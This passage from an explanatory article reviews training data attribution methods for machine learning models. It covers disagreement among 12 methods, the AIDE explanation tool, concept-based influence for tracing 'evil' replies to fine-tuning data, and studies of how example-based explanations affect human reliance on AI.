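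Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since just 20 examples have more than a million subsets. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) left them out of a comparison of explanation methods partly because even sampling approximations would be impractical to repeat for every query.

### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often rank the same training data differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, from November 2026, compares 12 methods from four families, based respectively on gradients, the model's own representations, embeddings from separate models, and shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents.

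Rankings agreed moderately within a family and only slightly across families. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were almost uncorrelated. These patterns were similar for all the models, so they are unlikely to be specific to one of them.

The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and methods based on embeddings.

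Plain gradients were good at predicting the choices of a method that also corrects for curvature, even though the two methods' rankings had almost no correlation on average. The predictor uses only the difference between two documents' scores, so it can do little more than keep the first method's order or reverse it, and it learns which to do separately for each query. A method that ranks everything backwards therefore counts as highly predictable. This explanation is more likely than the paper's suggestion that methods can agree on the relative importance of two documents while disagreeing about the whole ranking. For a single query, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about +0.5 or −0.5. If the sign varies between queries, the average can be close to zero. Someone who wanted to replace one method with another that needs less compute would then need to know for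 which queries to reverse the order.

The paper favours one explanation for the low agreement across families, that they measure different kinds of influence, and suggests combining them for a fuller picture. This is plausible because two methods can correctly answer different questions. For example, datamodels describe typical models rather than one particular model. When Nematov and colleagues tried them on a photograph of a dog and a fish, about 20% of the models trained to compute the scores gave a different label from the model under study. In cases like this, the datamodels sometimes explained the opposite label.

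The other reading is that some methods measure influence poorly, since two noisy measurements of the same quantity will also disagree. If each method's scores correlated at only 0.4 with its own scores from a second training run, two methods with exactly the same target would typically correlate at about 0.4 with each other. The comparison did not check any method's scores against retraining, so it cannot distinguish the two readings.

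Two further experiments could show why the methods disagree. Repeating each method on models from several training runs would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Removing groups of documents and retraining would then show which methods predict the effects of removal. If two methods that disagree both predict these effects, and combining them predicts the effects better than either alone, they capture different parts of influence. If only one predicts the effects, the other is not a good measure of influence, though it may still describe similarity correctly.

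Yadav and Chaudhuri made this kind of comparison in their retraining experiment and found little difference between removing nearest neighbours and removing the examples that influence functions selected. They attribute this to having calculated influence for only a sample of the training set. They did not measure the variation between training runs, so their result doesn't settle the question either.

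Until someone does such experiments, people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make, as the comparison of 12 methods warns. Naming the method before looking at its results would make this harder.

### From a list to a tested reason

A list of training examples can suggest a reason for a prediction, which someone then has to test. Nematov and colleagues designed AIDE to make the suggested reason easier to see. It uses influence functions to find training examples that support or oppose a prediction, then splits each set by whether the examples have the predicted label. For a message classified as spam, the user can see four groups: spam that supports the prediction, ordinary messages that support it by contrast, ordinary messages that oppose it, and spam that opposes it by contrast.

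Within each group, AIDE favours examples that strongly influence the prediction, are close to the query in the model's representation and differ from one another. Showing varied examples makes the list more informative, but it can hide duplicates. One displayed message may represent fifty copies, so the display should also give the number of copies.

In one test, a model labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. The dog photographs that supported this answer contained people, while the fish photographs that supported it by contrast did not. Nematov and colleagues suspected that the model treated people as a sign of a dog, so they looked for other fish that it had mistaken for dogs and found photographs with people in them.

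This is better than stopping at the list, but they did not report how often the model correctly labelled fish photographed with people. Editing the person out of the photograph and checking whether the label changes would be a more direct test. To trace the mistake to the training data, one could retrain the model without the dog photographs that contain people, and separately without an equal number of dog photographs that do not. If only the first change corrects the mistake, the people in the dog photographs are probably responsible.

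Researchers can also plant a reason in the training data and check whether a method finds examples of it. Nematov and colleagues added 110 French messages to a set of English text messages and labelled 88 of them as spam. In another version, they labelled most short messages containing a question mark as spam. The table gives the share of supporting examples that followed the planted rule.

| Planted rule | AIDE | Influence functions | TracIn |
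|---|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | 99% | 93% | 22% |
| Short messages with a question mark are spam | 88% | 52% | 29% |

AIDE's advantage may come from similarity more than influence. When choosing examples, it weighted closeness at 0.8 and influence at 0.2, and the comparison did not include plain nearest neighbours. A search for similar messages might have found the French ones just as well. A person would still have to notice what the examples had in common.

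Comparing two queries that differ in only one property can help isolate the effect of that property. Suppose that training message A has an influence of 0.50 on a French query and 0.48 on its English translation, while message B has an influence of 0.20 and 0.02. A ranks first for the French query, but the difference between the two queries is 0.18 for B and only 0.02 for A, so B is more informative about the effect of the language. Sindlinger and colleagues used this kind of subtraction in their grammar tests.

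Some properties, such as hostility, are hard to isolate by editing a query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead start from a direction v in the model's representation that researchers have associated with a concept. The strength of the concept in a query q is the dot product of v and the query's representation:

f(q) = v · h(q)

They then replace the gradient of the query's loss in the influence formula with the gradient of f. With the same approximation as before, removing training example z changes the strength of the concept by about

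(1/n) ∇f(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative value means the example strengthened the concept. The score therefore measures the example's effect on a concept, such as "evil", rather than on the exact words of one reply.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on four datasets that mixed ordinary examples with equal numbers of bad ones: abnormal opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They ranked the examples, retrained the models on parts of the data, and had another language model rate how evil their replies were, from 0 to 100. With Qwen2.5-7B, ranking by concept gave the best results on all four datasets. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the rating, and training on only those examples raised it. For insecure code, the rating rose from close to 1 with all the data to about ten times that with only the highest-ranked examples.

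The researchers retrained the models, so this is good evidence that the evil replies depended on the selected examples as a group. It doesn't show that the chosen direction caused any particular reply. One could test that by suppressing the direction while the model answers and seeing whether the reply changes. In Steerling-8B, concepts contribute directly to the score of each possible word, so a developer can suppress one and observe the effect.

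Ranking by concept takes about as long as an ordinary influence function, 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the calculation of the curvature. A faster version, which took 57 seconds, scores each training example by the dot product of its representation and the concept direction, without using gradients. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely for the mathematical mistakes. It measures how strongly an example expresses the concept, so on its own it supports a claim about similarity, not influence.

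Kowal and colleagues also used concepts to describe groups of training examples. They grouped the data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a violent reply about revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked groups such as legal terms and tax relief highest, which matched incidental details of the reply. Ranking by concept instead found groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups and retraining also changed the evil rating more when they ranked the groups by concept.

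These group names describe topics in the training data as a Gemma model represents them, because the autoencoder came from that model. The reply came from a Qwen model, so the names don't show which features the fine-tuned model used.

### What people do with the examples

Examples may help people even when they don't reveal a model's reasoning. Chen, Liao and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) with 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI prediction. For eight cases, they also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and for the other eight, they saw the two most similar training examples,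 with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

The AI was right in 10 of the 16 cases. The table shows the share of correct decisions, calculated from the counts in the study.

| Task | Help | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 73% | 41% | 61% |
| Income | Prediction and feature scores | 86% | 18% | 61% |
| Income | Prediction and two examples | 91% | 38% | 71% |
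| Profession | None | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Profession | Prediction and feature scores | 89% | 23% | 64% |
| Profession | Prediction and two examples | 85% | 49% | 71% |

People often followed the AI when it was wrong if they saw feature scores, but with examples they did about as well on these cases as they had alone. Just copying the correct answers of the two examples would not have achieved this, as it would have given only 63% on the income task and 60% on the profession task.

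Most of the help seems to have come from seeing the AI's other mistakes. In 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong and participants saw examples, it had also been wrong about both examples. Participants made the right decision in 20 of these 23, compared with 14 of the other 55. The AI was never wrong about both examples when its prediction for the new case was right. But users would never see this warning with a network that fits its training data perfectly, because it would be right about every training example. The display would then need labelled examples from outside the training data.

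Chen and colleagues emphasise that people with examples did better than either people or the AI alone. That result depends on the share of AI mistakes in the test, which the researchers deliberately set higher than normal, lowering the AI's accuracy to 62.5%. On ordinary data, its accuracy was 80.8% for income and 75.4% for professions. If participants had been right as often as they were in the test, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, their accuracy on ordinary data would have been about 81% and 76%, practically the same as the AI's alone.

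The design also leaves the effect of the examples uncertain. No group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study can't separate the benefit of the examples from that of the prediction. Participants always worked alone first, so practice may have helped them later. Chen and colleagues call the numbers exploratory.

Other studies have found that examples can make people trust a model too much. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which found examples less useful than feature scores for deciding when to rely on an AI. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, concludes that example-based explanations are persuasive and often make people rely more on predictions, even wrong ones. Showing the AI's past mistakes, as Chen and colleagues did, may help prevent this, but these studies don't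 show how much of the difference in findings it explains.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran an adapted version of the experiment with 14 AI models in place of the people. On the income task, every model's results across the three conditions had a positive rank correlation with the human results, but only four models reproduced the human order exactly. With only three conditions, a positive correlation is weak evidence, because a model scores the same 0.5 whether it swaps no help with feature scores, which were only half a percentage point apart for people, or does better without help than with examples. On the profession task, the models did so well without help that explanations could add little. Kenny and colleagues recommend such tests as a complement to studies with people.

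People's opinions of explanations are weaker evidence. Nematov and colleagues asked 33 volunteers to rate AIDE. For correct predictions, 88% of those with advanced knowledge of machine learning and 87% of the rest agreed that the explanation helped them understand the model. For wrong predictions, the figures were 88% and 67%. All the volunteers agreed that the contrasting groups improved their understanding. But they rated only AIDE, and the study did not test whether they had understood the model correctly. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes that people's impressions of explanations do not necessarily match the measured benefit. It also cites a study in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate a model's accuracy. A training example that influenced a prediction but looks irrelevant could have the same effect.

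A better test of understanding would be to ask people to predict the model's answers to new cases, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Nematov and colleagues did. The closest result comes from an experiment by Warren and colleagues, which Kenny and colleagues describe. People learned how a formula estimates blood alcohol, then predicted its results for new cases. Those who had been shown how a change to a case would alter the result were right 63.6% of the time, against 59.0% for those shown no explanation. The altered cases were hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show whether real training examples would help as much.
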